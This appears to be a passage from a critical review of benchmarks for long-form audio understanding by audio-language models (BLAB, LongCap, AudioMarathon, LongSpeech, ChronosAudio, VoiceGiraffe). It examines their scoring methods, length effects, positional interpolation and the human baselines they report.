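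Kutsakov, Sadovina and colleagues (2026), in *GigaChat Audio*, ran a similar comparison on recordings of realistic length. Their model receives written time markers, such as 00:12:00, between the audio tokens. They trained versions with and without the markers and scored them by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals by the total time that the two cover. The averages, in percent, were:

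| Recording length | No markers | One per minute | One every 7 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 1 minute | 38.1 | 40.6 | 54.0 |
| 2–5 minutes | 34.0 | 53.0 | 64.4 |
| 20–40 minutes | 14.2 | 53.8 | 65.2 |

Accuracy falls by more than half between the shortest and longest recordings without markers, but rises with one marker per minute. The recordings are the same length in both columns, and the markers add only about 2% to the number of tokens, so most of the drop comes from missing information about time. The markers hardly affected the model's grasp of the content. A language model judging its summaries of the 20–40 minute recordings scored their content 88.1 out of 100 with markers and 87.5 without.

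The length of the training audio also matters. Kutsakov and colleagues found that models trained only on short audio failed on long recordings, while models trained only on long audio got worse on short ones. Neither experiment used Gemini 2.0, whose internal design is not public, so although they show that missing time information can produce a gap like BLAB's, it is unclear how much of BLAB's gap it explains.

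### Noise, silence and a clip in the middle

Ahia and colleagues also tested how much models rely on the audio. They replaced recordings with silence or with Gaussian noise, which sounds like a steady hiss, and asked how many people were speaking. They gave Gemini an hour of this audio, and gave Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 2 five minutes. The correct answer was zero, but the models often gave another number, and did so more for silence than for noise. They conclude that models rely more on the prompt than on the audio.

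The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A typical question asks for "the number of unique voices detected in this sound file", and the instructions require a number with no explanation. This wording suggests that there are voices to count and leaves the model no room to object. A model could attend closely to real speech and still be badly prepared for an hour of silence. The paper also contrasts its result with earlier work on MMAU, where some models handled noise in short clips well, but MMAU uses different questions. Asking the same question about 30 seconds of silence would have isolated the effect of length.

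In the next experiment, which has a better design, the team placed 30-second clips from BLAB-Mini at different points in an hour of noise or silence and again asked for the number of speakers. The clip and the correct answer stay the same at every position, so the number of speakers, the output limit and the tolerance can't affect the comparison. Gemini did best when the clip was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. Noise around the clip hurt performance more than silence did.

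Text models show the same pattern, known as "lost in the middle" after the title of a paper by Liu and colleagues. Even models built for long inputs are less accurate when the information they need is in the middle of the input than when it is at the start or end. In BLAB's version, the evidence spans at most 30 seconds, so the lower accuracy in the middle comes from failing to find or use a passage rather than from failing to link distant moments.

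This failure is slightly strange, because half a minute of speech should be easy to notice in an hour of noise. In a real meeting, other speech surrounds the relevant remark, which could make a remark in the middle even harder to find. But few models will have been trained on an hour of pure noise, and the unfamiliar input may itself cause errors. The pattern also varied between models. With five-minute inputs, Phi-4 did best when the clip was in the middle, while Audio Flamingo 2 did poorly almost everywhere and slightly better at the end. Speaker counting also leaves little room for accuracy to fall, since Gemini got at most 31% of the clips right even without the noise.

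Results on the ordinary recordings also suggest a position effect. Gemini located advertisements better when they came at the beginning of a podcast, and it identified their start times more accurately than their end times. Ahia and colleagues suspect that the models were estimating where advertisements usually go instead of detecting them. A model that guessed that podcasts open with an advertisement would show the same pattern of scores as one that remembered the beginning well.

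### Newer models on BLAB

These first results come from models that Google has since replaced. In *Listening with Time*, Shao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the advertisement task, using only podcasts of up to 30 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean IoU of 43.8%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36.2% and Qwen3-Omni 15.7%. The team's own model, LAT-Audio, which produces a rough timeline and then reprocesses selected parts of the audio, reached 49.3%.

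The 2025 scores of 4.93 and 0.15 are F1 on podcasts that average 70 minutes, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The switch from F1 to IoU probably doesn't explain the rise, because IoU is stricter. For a single interval, an IoU of 43.8% corresponds to an F1 of about 61. The shorter podcasts must explain some of the rise, and better models probably explain a lot.

Shao and colleagues also cut the podcasts into one-minute windows and had models go through them in order until they found an advertisement. Qwen3-Omni improved from 15.7% to 26.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 43.8% to 34.9%. BLAB's advertisements last about a minute, so they will usually cross from one window into the next, which makes them harder to find with this method. Qwen3-Omni improved anyway, which suggests that long inputs hurt its performance a lot. The split advertisements alone could explain Gemini's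 drop.

It is unclear whether newer Gemini models still get worse as recordings get longer. On a separate benchmark by Shao and colleagues, with recordings of up to 30 minutes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's localization score fell from 62.6 to 16.1 as length increased, dropping sharply after 15 minutes. But Kutsakov and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on longer recordings, with 39.3 on those under a minute and 56.1 on those of 20 to 40 minutes. The two results come from different models and data, and longer recordings may also contain longer intervals, which a model's predictions can overlap more easily.

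A second test by Kutsakov and colleagues avoids the problem of interval length. They asked models when someone said a particular phrase, three to five seconds long, in a meeting of 15 to 50 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of one second, compared with nearly five minutes for Qwen3-Omni. Gemini 3 Flash could still have made large errors on up to half of the questions, but the result shows that it can find and time short passages in long recordings. Gemini 2.0's failure on BLAB's named entities was therefore not due to a fixed limit of audio-language models.

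### Scoring an hour of timestamped output

A single F1 score is similar for a model that stops writing after 90 seconds, one whose timestamps drift and one that mishears. *LongCap* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to separate some of these errors. In its task, a model writes a timeline of everything audible in a recording, giving each event a start time, an end time and a structured description with attributes such as the speaker's emotion or the instruments playing.

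To compare two timelines, a text model first groups predicted and reference events that describe the same occurrence. It proposes three groupings, and each score uses the most favorable one. The timeline error rate is

TER = (missed time + false-alarm time + confused time) / reference time,

where confused time is time when the model reports activity but assigns it to the wrong group. The granularity error rate measures whether the model divided the sound into the right events:

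GER = (shared time − matched time + duplicated time) / total length of the reference events.

Shared time is the overlap between the two timelines within each group, and matched time is the overlap that remains when each event can pair with only one other. If a model splits a 10-second event into two 5-second halves, TER is 0 because the halves cover the right time. GER is (10 − 5)/10, or 50%, because only one half can pair with the original. A third score compares the descriptions attribute by attribute, but only counts matches if a predicted and a reference event in the group overlap or are within five seconds of each other, again a fixed tolerance.

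TER and GER together make it easy to see when a model stopped early, but GER is not informative on its own. If the sound events in an hour-long recording were spread evenly, a model that perfectly described the first 90 seconds and then stopped would have a TER of about 97.5%. Its GER would be zero, because it made no mistakes in dividing up the part it covered. In practice, some competing models had very low granularity errors on long recordings because they had described so little.

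LongCap's models avoid BLAB's output problem by writing text as they process the audio. They take in 8 to 32 seconds at a time and describe the events that ended in that piece, keeping all earlier audio and text in the context window. Each piece can have up to 8,192 tokens of output, about as many as Gemini 2.0 had for the entire hour. The models also give times relative to the start of the piece, which keeps the numbers small. When times were counted from the start of the recording, identifying who spoke and when failed completely beyond the 20 minutes covered in training. An and colleagues observed a similar failure beyond 16 seconds.

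Tian and colleagues tested two models, each with 2 billion parameters, on the same 15 recordings of 50 to 78 minutes. The model that took in the whole recording before transcribing it had a word error rate of 80.6%, while the one that worked piece by piece had 12.7%. This suggests that how a model produces a long answer can matter more than how long the audio is. But whole-recording input doesn't always lead to such high error rates, since VibeVoice-ASR, a speech recognition model that handles up to an hour in one pass, had an error rate of 14.2% on the same set.

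Full descriptions are still much less accurate on long recordings. After extra training on longer audio, LongCap's 35-billion-parameter model had a TER of 12.4% on clips of up to a minute and 41.1% on full recordings. The long set has only four recordings (two films and two shows), and the short clips aren't excerpts from them. BLAB and BLAB-Mini are better matched in that respect.

LongCap also tests long-range dependencies. The model can link each event to an earlier related one, such as the previous time the same person spoke. Tian and colleagues scored how well these links agree with those that two language models drew from the text of the reference timeline. For their largest model, with 122 billion parameters, F1 was 68.1% on short clips and 14.8% on the four long recordings. They then gave a text model the human-corrected events, which removes hearing and timing errors. It scored 70.4%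 and 19.7%, so most of the drop remained.

This is better evidence than anything in BLAB that models have difficulty with distant connections, though the reference connections come from language models that were not given the audio, and may be wrong. The score also counts indirect connections, so one missing link can separate everything before it from everything after it. Errors accumulate as they do when counting over many short windows. At 95% accuracy per link, a character who appears 100 times in a film would almost never stay connected throughout.

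## AudioMarathon, LongSpeech and ChronosAudio: long audio made from existing clips or synthetic speech

Two people had to listen to each of BLAB's hour-long recordings just to count the speakers. Making long audio from short clips or text that already have answers takes less work. AudioMarathon (He and colleagues) does this mostly by joining clips into files of 90 to 300 seconds. LongSpeech (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) joins short utterances into more than 100,000 segments of about 10 minutes each. ChronosAudio (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses no recordings, only synthetic speech generated from text, in lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes.

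All three teams report that current models do badly on long audio. A good part of these results comes from how the teams made the audio and scored the answers.

### What the recordings consist of

AudioMarathon has 6,567 items and 392 hours of audio, drawn from ten existing datasets. He et al. wrote a script to join the clips and checked about 10% of each set by hand. Transcription scores are the percentage of correct words. The other tasks are multiple-choice and scored by F1. The table gives the best result among 16 models.

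| Task | Material | Items | Best model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcription | audiobooks | 204 | 98.1 | – |
| Questions about a passage | school reading tests, read by a synthesizer | 820 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Counting named entities | parliamentary speech | 490 | 30.9 | 45.1 |
| Sound events | household sounds | 254 | 78.4 | 96.2 |
| Music genre | 30-second tracks | 120 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
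| Acoustic scene | 10-second city recordings | 1,145 | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Real or partly fake speech | real and doctored clips | 776 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| Emotion | acted sentences | 185 | 54.3 | 90.8 |
| Speaker's age | celebrity interviews | 959 | 40.7 | 71.4 |
| Speaker's gender | celebrity interviews | 1,614 | 99.3 | 97.0 |

(The paper's appendix misdescribes two of the sources, presenting the doctored clips as a Korean corpus on aging voices and the acted sentences as recordings of voice disorders. The dataset card that He and colleagues published has descriptions that fit the tasks.)

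LongSpeech takes 34% of its material from Common Voice, in which volunteers record short sentences, 30% from financial calls and 20% from parliamentary meetings. The rest is mainly audiobooks, TED talks and Mandarin speech, plus 350 synthesized film dialogues. For the audiobooks and financial calls, Yang and colleagues grouped utterances by speaker and chapter and joined them in sequence, which restores much of the original continuity. For Common Voice, they used software to group sentences with similar meanings and to vary the voices. At five seconds per sentence, a 10-minute file would contain 120 sentences.

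ChronosAudio takes its text from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and its voices from the speech synthesizer F5-TTS. It has 3,000 short recordings (30 seconds to 5 minutes), 2,000 medium ones (5 to 10 minutes) and 1,000 long ones (10 to 20 minutes). Each recording is used for six tasks, which makes 36,000 test items. The paper's figures for the amount of audio are inconsistent. It reports a total of 237 hours and an average of 322 seconds, but 6,000 recordings of that average length would last 537 hours, and even if every recording were the minimum length for its range, the total would be 358 hours.

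### A four-minute file that needs only one of its tracks

AudioMarathon takes a music collection with 100 thirty-second tracks in each of ten genres and joins the tracks into 120 four-minute files, with about eight tracks per file. Suppose one file consists of eight blues tracks, and the question is which of four genres it belongs to. The model receives 6,000 audio tokens instead of 750, but any one of the eight tracks is enough to answer the question. A person who knows that each file has only one genre can confirm the answer in a few seconds, so the temporal certificate is as short as it was for a single track. A model that processed only the first 30 seconds would do as well as it does on single tracks.

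The longer file may even be easier. If a model recognizes the genre of 70% of tracks and its errors are independent across tracks, a majority vote over eight tracks is right more than 80% of the time.

An experiment on saving computation shows how much the tasks differ in this respect. He and colleagues discarded audio tokens at random and measured how far scores fell. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni:

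| Task | All audio tokens | A random 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Music genre | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Sound events | 70.2 | 65.9 |
| Emotion | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Acoustic scene | 69.3 | 60.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 82.3 | 58.1 |
| Transcription | 94.7 | 0.0 |

The experiment shows that the evidence for genre is highly redundant, while transcription needs nearly every token. It doesn't prove that one short stretch of audio is enough to identify the genre, because the remaining tokens come from all parts of the file and the model discards the others only at its second layer, after tokens have had a chance to exchange information.

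In 61% of AudioMarathon's items, the task is to identify gender, age, scene, genre or emotion, all of which stay the same throughout a file. The AudioMarathon paper says that the benchmark requires multi-hop reasoning, but it bases this on the school reading tests, which make up 12% of the items.

Counting named entities does require the whole recording. An example on the dataset card offers 49, 51, 52 and 46 as possible answers, so missing a few names is enough to get it wrong. Joining clips suits this task because the correct total is the sum of the counts for each clip. But the models score between 12 and 31, and random guessing scores about 25. The card's example also gives the entity count as 49 but lists the correct option as D, which is 46. If the real answer key has many such mismatches, they would push every score towards chance. People scored 45.1, so the key can't be entirely wrong,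 but the models' low scores are weak evidence about long audio.

The abstract reports clear drops in performance as audio gets longer. But the results can't support that claim, because they give a single score per task with no breakdown by length.

### LongSpeech's questions about order and joins

LongSpeech also tests only one length. Half of its 30,100 test items are transcription, and another fifth are translation. The remaining tasks are summarizing, identifying the language, counting speakers, naming the overall mood, counting unrelated pieces, and answering questions about the order of topics. Yang and colleagues tested three audio-language models on these six tasks and also tested three other systems on transcription.

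The questions about order come closest to testing a long-range dependency. One asks which topic came tenth, so the model has to follow the sequence of topics through the recording. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, Voxtral got 23.7% fully right, Audio Flamingo 3 got 6.1%, and DashengLM got 0.5%. There is no version with shorter recordings, so these scores could reflect the length of the audio or trouble deciding where one topic ends and the next begins.

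In another task, the model must count the unrelated pieces in a file, which tests whether it can detect the artificial joins. It could in principle do this by noticing a change of microphone or background noise, without following what anyone says. Even so, the best score was 25.7%, compared with 35.3% for counting speakers.

On LongSpeech's transcription task, Audio Flamingo 3 had a character error rate of 160%, meaning it made more errors than there were characters in the correct text. On AudioMarathon's audiobooks, which last one to four minutes, it got 94.3% of words right. Length may explain part of the difference, but LongSpeech also includes several languages and noisier speech. DashengLM wrote only strings such as "[music]" when it received a full recording, so Yang and colleagues cut the audio into segments for it.

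*Speech-XL* (2026), which introduces a model and tests it on LongSpeech and AudioMarathon, describes LongSpeech as a test of long-range logical reasoning. This description fits the questions about topic order better than transcription and translation, which make up most of the benchmark.

### Which ChronosAudio tasks fall by over 90%

Luo and colleagues are the only one of the three teams to report scores by length. Their main finding is that performance falls by more than 90% in some tasks between the short and long recordings. The averages below cover eight open and eight closed models:

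| Task | Open, short | Open, long | Closed, short | Closed, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the last word | 13.8 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| Timing a sentence | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Transcription | 28.1 | 0.0 | 44.4 | 6.9 |
| Transcribing one speaker | 9.7 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Answering a question | 22.1 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 3.9 |
| Summary | 41.0 | 14.1 | 76.5 | 62.2 |

Scores fall by over 90% for both open and closed models on naming the last word and timing a sentence, for open models on transcription, and for closed models on transcribing one speaker. The paper also reports a 91% drop for closed models on transcription, from 42.66 to 3.86, but those averages leave out three of the eight models, the ones with the highest scores on long recordings: Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo. With all eight, the drop is 84%.

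The timing scores are near zero because an answer earns nothing if it is off by more than 0.1 seconds. Within that limit, it earns 1 − Δt/0.1 points, where Δt is the error in seconds. A model that located every sentence perfectly but rounded to the nearest second would score about 10 out of 100 on average. The best score on short recordings was 7.4, and every model scored zero by the middle tier. Luo and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that a larger error lands on a different syllable or word, but a one-second error would be fine for someone looking for a remark in a 20-minute recording.

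The question-answering scale is also misleading, because a perfect answer earns only 50 out of 100. The score is half a point for an exact match, minus half the share of the answer that the reference doesn't support. The best score on short audio, 34.0, is therefore better than it looks.

Transcription scores combine word accuracy and similarity of meaning in equal parts. Seven models also took AudioMarathon's transcription test, which uses recordings of similar length to ChronosAudio's short ones:

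| Model | AudioMarathon, 1–4 minutes | ChronosAudio, 0.5–5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 98.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 94.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.4 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 97.4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 94.4 and 94.7 (two versions) | 41.9 |

Clean synthetic speech should be easy to transcribe, and giving credit for similar meaning should make the scoring more lenient, so a gap of more than 40 points at the same length suggests a problem with the synthesized audio, the prompts, the output settings or the grading.

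A limit on output length would explain the pattern for closed models quite well. If recordings are spread evenly within each tier and models stop after a fixed number of words, the score should fall in inverse proportion to length, from 44.4 on short recordings to about 16 on middle ones and 8 on long ones. The measured averages were 18.2 and 6.9. Closed models lost only 19% on summaries, which are short however long the recording is. BLAB's word task had the same problem.

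An output limit can't explain why models fail to name the last word, because the answer is a single word. The task has no long-range dependency either, because the evidence lasts less than a second and comes at the end of the audio. In the paper's examples, Qwen2-Audio refused to answer, named a wrong word, or wrote "speech" hundreds of times. It was trained on clips of about 30 seconds, so ten minutes of audio is far outside its training range. Gemini 3.0 Pro's results are harder to explain. It named the last word in only 26.7% of short recordings and 0.3% of long ones, yet Kutsakov and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash could locate a phrase in a long meeting to within about a second.

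### Attention dilution and the 50% recovery

Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to attention dilution. They plotted the attention weights of three open models for the first, middle and last parts of long recordings. In the first part the weights form a sharp diagonal, so each token attends mostly to nearby tokens, but by the last part the weights are spread out.

This explanation is plausible, but the plots don't establish it. A model's attention weights for each token add up to one, so with more tokens the average weight has to fall, even in a model that works well. Diffuse attention may also be a result of the failure, appearing after the model has started repeating a word. Testing the explanation requires changing the attention and seeing whether the scores recover.

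To do this, they fine-tuned the three models with two restricted forms of attention. Sliding-window attention lets each token use only a fixed number of preceding tokens. Sparse attention adds a set of tokens that every position can use. Sparse attention worked better, and the paper concludes that such methods recover only 50% of a model's ability on short audio.

The 50% figure comes from one model on one task in the middle tier. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 50.1 in transcription on short recordings and 16.8 on middle ones. Sparse attention raised the second score to 25.2, which is half the short-recording score but recovers only 8.4 of the 33.3 lost points, or 25%. On other tasks, the same model came much closer to its short-recording scores, reaching 20.9 against 22.5 for naming the last word and 29.3 against 30.5 for answering questions. So 50% isn't an upper limit on recovery, and the experiment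 doesn't cover the long tier.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Its full-attention scores are identical to the original models' scores, so they come from models without the extra training. MiniCPM-o's score for transcribing one speaker rose from 0 to 15.7 on middle-length recordings, but the original model had scored only 4.9 on short ones. The training must therefore have taught it the task rather than restored an ability it had lost. The models with sliding-window attention also had extra training and gained less, which is some evidence that sparse attention helps. Testing a model fine-tuned with full attention would have settled whether it does.

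Training also limited sequences to 8,192 tokens, or about five and a half minutes of audio at 25 tokens per second. The middle recordings last five to ten minutes, so if the limit applied to the audio, the models were rarely trained on a complete recording.

### Extending the context by changing positions

Luo and colleagues leave another remedy, frequency-based positional interpolation, for future work. Chaichana, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Partial YaRN, in *Extending Audio Context for Long-Form Understanding in Large Audio-Language Models*. They hypothesized that models already understand audio well enough and that the main obstacle is unfamiliar positions.

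Many language models keep track of order through rotation. They turn each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention score between a token at position m and another at position n is

score = qᵀ R(n − m) k,

where q and k are the two vectors before rotation and R(n − m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. A model trained on 30-second clips has little experience of audio tokens more than 30 seconds apart. Position interpolation divides the rotation per step by s = L′/L, where L is the familiar length and L′ the new one. To double the length, a step of 10 degrees becomes 5, and the longer recording fits into the familiar range of angles.

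The drawback is that neighboring tokens become harder to tell apart. The vectors contain many pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds. YaRN, a method developed for text models, leaves the fastest rotations unchanged because they carry information about nearby tokens. It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on a few tokens. Partial YaRN applies both techniques only to the audio and leaves text positions unchanged.

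Chaichana and colleagues tested Partial YaRN on natural recordings cut to 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, with four-option questions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The unmodified Qwen2-Audio scored 75.9% at two minutes and 22.0% at ten, slightly below chance. Partial YaRN raised the ten-minute score to 48.0% without training. Applying YaRN to the text as well gave 47.6%, so limiting it to the audio made little difference here.

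The effect was larger after fine-tuning. A version of Qwen2-Audio trained on two-minute recordings scored 97.6% on new recordings of that length and 32.8% on ten-minute ones. Interpolating the audio positions during the test raised the ten-minute score to 75.6%. Another version, trained on two-minute recordings with positions stretched or compressed to mimic other lengths, scored 75.1% without interpolation during the test and 81.7% with it.

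This is much stronger evidence about a cause than the attention plots, because the trained model, the recordings and the questions stay the same, and changing only the position numbers adds 43 points. Most of that model's failure at ten minutes was therefore not due to an inability to process the audio. The result is weaker evidence about long-range dependencies, because the team wrote each question to focus on a different part of the recording, so finding one passage will usually be enough to answer it.

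### What joining and synthesis gain and lose

Luo and colleagues say they use synthetic speech because it provides exact transcripts and timestamps, lets them control length, and avoids private or restricted recordings. Joining existing clips has similar advantages and scales well. LongSpeech's 100,000 segments total about 17,000 hours, 20 times as much audio as BLAB. A synthesizer can still skip or mispronounce words, so the audio may not match the script.

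Control over length may be the most useful of these advantages, because it allows a test that is rarely possible with natural recordings. A team could keep a question and its evidence fixed, surround the evidence with 1, 5 or 20 minutes of other speech, and measure the effect of length alone. None of the three benchmarks reports such a test. AudioMarathon's script can produce files of different lengths from the same material, but the paper doesn't compare results across them. ChronosAudio uses different recordings in each tier. BLAB's experiment with a 30-second clip in an hour of noise comes closer, though real speech would make a better background.

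Long audio made by joining short clips mainly lacks continuity. In a real meeting, someone at minute 40 may withdraw a promise made at minute 5, or refer to "the second option" without repeating what it was. Common Voice sentences joined in a row have no such links, even if they are all about the same subject, so a question about the joined file tends to depend on one piece, on any piece, or on a total across pieces. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026) criticizes several earlier benchmarks for joining short clips instead of using native long recordings. This objection is weaker for audiobook chapters, where the joined passages belong together, and for passages synthesized from a single coherent text.

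Joins can also interfere with the task. In AudioMarathon's fake-speech test, some clips are real and others contain inserted synthetic segments. A join between two real clips may sound like the same kind of edit. If half the files are fake, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 33. The six closed models scored between 31 and 35, so they may have done roughly that. It isn't clear whether they called everything fake because of the joins or everything real because they missed the edits. People scored 100, so the joins didn't mislead human listeners.

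Synthetic speech lacks the background noise, interruptions and overlapping voices that make real meetings hard to follow. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and are preparing a version called ChronosAudio-Real. LongAudioSpan instead inserts a few events into a natural recording, so its makers know the answers without having to construct the rest of the audio.

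## VoiceGiraffe: combining distant moments in intact recordings

A team at Alibaba's Future Living Lab released VoiceGiraffe in May 2026. The benchmark uses complete recordings instead of joined clips. Its 123 recordings, in English and Chinese, come from sports commentary, e-sports, TV dramas, news and podcasts. They average 55 minutes, and about a third last more than an hour. Of the 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 are single-hop, meaning the answer is in one place in the recording. The other 500 are multi-hop and require two or more separate pieces of evidence.

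*VoiceGiraffe* names memory as the main bottleneck. Models did better at ordering a few striking events than at keeping track of small, scattered ones, while people did the reverse. The scores fit this explanation as well as several others, and the human scores are based on few answers.

### From recordings to questions

The team searched public platforms with keyword lists and kept recordings between 30 minutes and two hours long. They then used speech-detection software to cut each recording into clips of 30 to 40 seconds. Because they know where each clip starts in the recording, they can convert a time within the clip into a time in the recording.

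Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni then wrote a caption for each clip, with a timestamped transcript, speaker labels, notes on how people sounded, and any sound effects or music. Its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, used all these captions and the full audio to write a caption for the whole recording, covering its themes, structure and links between events.

Google's Gemini 3.0 wrote the questions from the captions. For a single-hop question, it used one clip's caption and the whole-recording caption. For a multi-hop question, it looked for a chain of connected events in the whole-recording caption, then retrieved the captions of the clips involved. Some of its wrong answer options are meant to catch a model that has found only part of the evidence.

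Each question had to pass three filters. First, the team discarded questions that a text-only model could answer without the audio. Then a model that accepts audio checked that the clips contained the evidence. Finally, eight people reviewed the questions and answers.

| Task | Questions | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal localization | 250 | choose the time range of an event |
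| Semantic content | 200 | recall something that was said |
| Sound events | 200 | identify a noise or music |
| Voice properties | 350 | judge emotion, pitch, timbre, age or gender |
| Causal order | 250 | put events in the right sequence |
| Event tracking | 250 | count events or follow how something changes |

The text filter worked fairly well. In *ReListen*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni scored 34.5% on VoiceGiraffe when given only the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

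### How far apart the evidence is

According to the paper, multi-hop questions require evidence from two to four separate segments spanning tens of minutes. The examples Hsu and colleagues print cover much shorter spans. In one causal question, about an e-sports match, the model must work out which four of six numbered events happened in which order. The evidence runs from 41:05 to 42:38, which is 93 seconds, or about three clips. In a tracking question about a drama, the model must count the devices that characters name as purchases they regret, and the evidence lasts 140 seconds. That question also includes a description of the scene and its early position in the recording, which makes the search easier.

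Another of their results allows a rough estimate for the full set. They placed three 20-second windows at fixed points in each recording and checked whether any of them overlapped the evidence. If the evidence is one stretch of L seconds, equally likely to be anywhere in a recording of T seconds, the chance of an overlap is about

3(L + 20) / T.

The windows overlapped the evidence for 29.6% of tracking questions and 17.2% of causal ones. With T = 3,312 seconds, the average length of a recording, L is about five minutes for tracking and just under three for causal order. Only 31 questions have evidence that spans at least half the recording. So most multi-hop questions test whether a model can find a scene and follow it for a few minutes. This is harder than finding one remark, but few questions connect the beginning of a recording with its end.

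### Three ways to feed a model an hour of audio

Whole-recording input gives the model the complete audio and the question together. The caption pipeline suits models that accept only short clips. The model describes each 30-second window separately, about 110 for an average recording, then answers from the joined descriptions without processing the audio again. A third method gives the same captions to an external reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

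The team ran whole-recording input on four models, with these overall scores in percent:

| Model | Whole recording | Own captions | Own captions, read by GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 76.0 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 64.5 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 72.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 75.1 | 59.6 |

The Qwen models seem to do better with whole recordings than with captions because they can place events in time more accurately. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 147 more questions correctly from whole recordings, and 118 of these were about temporal localization, where its score rose from 44.8% to 92.0%. For the smaller Flash model, the entire gain came from temporal localization. The paper instead suggests that direct input helps by preserving fine acoustic detail.

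One likely reason is that these models receive written timestamps along with the audio, as *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* explains. When Hsu and colleagues added a written start time to each 30-second segment of a recording, the older Qwen3-Omni's score on these questions rose from 33.2% to 48.0%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 40.5% is hard to trust. From whole recordings, it answered only 53.0% of the questions about what people said, compared with 97.5% from its captions. Qwen3-Omni, a much weaker model on most tests, scored 49.6% overall on whole recordings in Hsu and colleagues' runs. On LongAudioSpan, whose recordings are about as long, Huang and colleagues measured 72.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with whole-recording input. They had its thinking mode on, while the VoiceGiraffe team lists it as off, but this seems unlikely to explain why it missed nearly half of the questions about what people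 said. The VoiceGiraffe paper concludes that an hour of audio can overwhelm some models. A fault in how the audio reached Gemini would fit the scores better, though that is a guess.

Scores also fell as recordings got longer. The closed models fell from 61.7% to 55.1% when given whole recordings and from 66.0% to 60.5% when given captions. The drops are similar, even though the caption pipeline never processes more than 30 seconds of sound at once. Much of the decline may therefore come from longer recordings having more content to search, or from differences between the programs, rather than from the length of the audio input.

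### What 30-second captions already contain

In a further experiment, the team gave every model's captions to Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2. Some of the overall scores were:

| Captions written by | Read by the same model | Read by GPT-5.2 | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.7 | 62.9 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.1 | 38.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 50.6 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
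| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 61.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 66.2 | 59.5 | 78.3 |

MiniCPM-o has only 9 billion parameters, but Gemini correctly answered 76.5% of the questions from MiniCPM-o's captions, slightly more than the best score on whole recordings. Descriptions of separate 30-second windows therefore contain most of the information needed to answer the questions. As with EgoSchema, this is probably because models wrote the questions from text descriptions.

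MiniCPM-o's own score of 3.7% is far below chance, so it probably failed to give its answers in a form the scoring software could recognize. This affects one of the paper's main results, that GPT-5.2 raised the open models' average from 37.2% to 55.4%. Without MiniCPM-o, the averages are 41.3% and 54.4%, and the gain shrinks from 18 points to 13.

### The human reference

People scored 70.5%. Eight annotators with native-level English and Chinese each answered a random set of 150 questions, half in each language. To save time, they answered several questions about each recording after listening once, whereas the models answered one question at a time with the full audio or text as input. People who could replay passages would probably do better, especially at giving times, so the human score is probably not the upper bound the paper describes.

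Eight people answering 150 questions each would produce 1,200 answers, but the published percentages don't fit that total. They exactly fit 373 answers, or a multiple of 373. If there were 373 answers, people got 263 right, which is 70.51%, and all six task scores and both subtotals also match. The margin of error would then be between 4 and 5 points either way, so Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's 5.5-point lead is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

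| Task | People | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, whole recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, own captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal localization | 63.9 | 92.0 | 79.6 |
| Semantic content | 90.7 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| Sound events | 79.6 | 64.0 | 57.0 |
| Voice properties | 79.2 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
| Causal order | 52.2 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| Event tracking | 61.1 | 59.6 | 69.6 |

The two best systems beat people mainly on temporal localization and causal order. Without temporal localization, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 72.8% and people score 72.1%. People remain clearly better at identifying sounds and somewhat better at judging voices. A model can fail at either task even in a ten-second clip.

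### Causal order, event tracking and memory

The memory claim is based on the last two rows. In 15 of the 17 sets of results in which a model answered from a whole recording or from its own captions, the score was higher on causal order than on tracking. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro on whole recordings, with 36.4% on causal order and 40.0% on tracking, and Qwen3-Omni on captions, with 45.6% and 47.2%. People scored 52.2% on causal order and 61.1% on tracking. The team infers that models can reason about prominent evidence once they have found it, but have trouble retaining and retrieving events over an hour.

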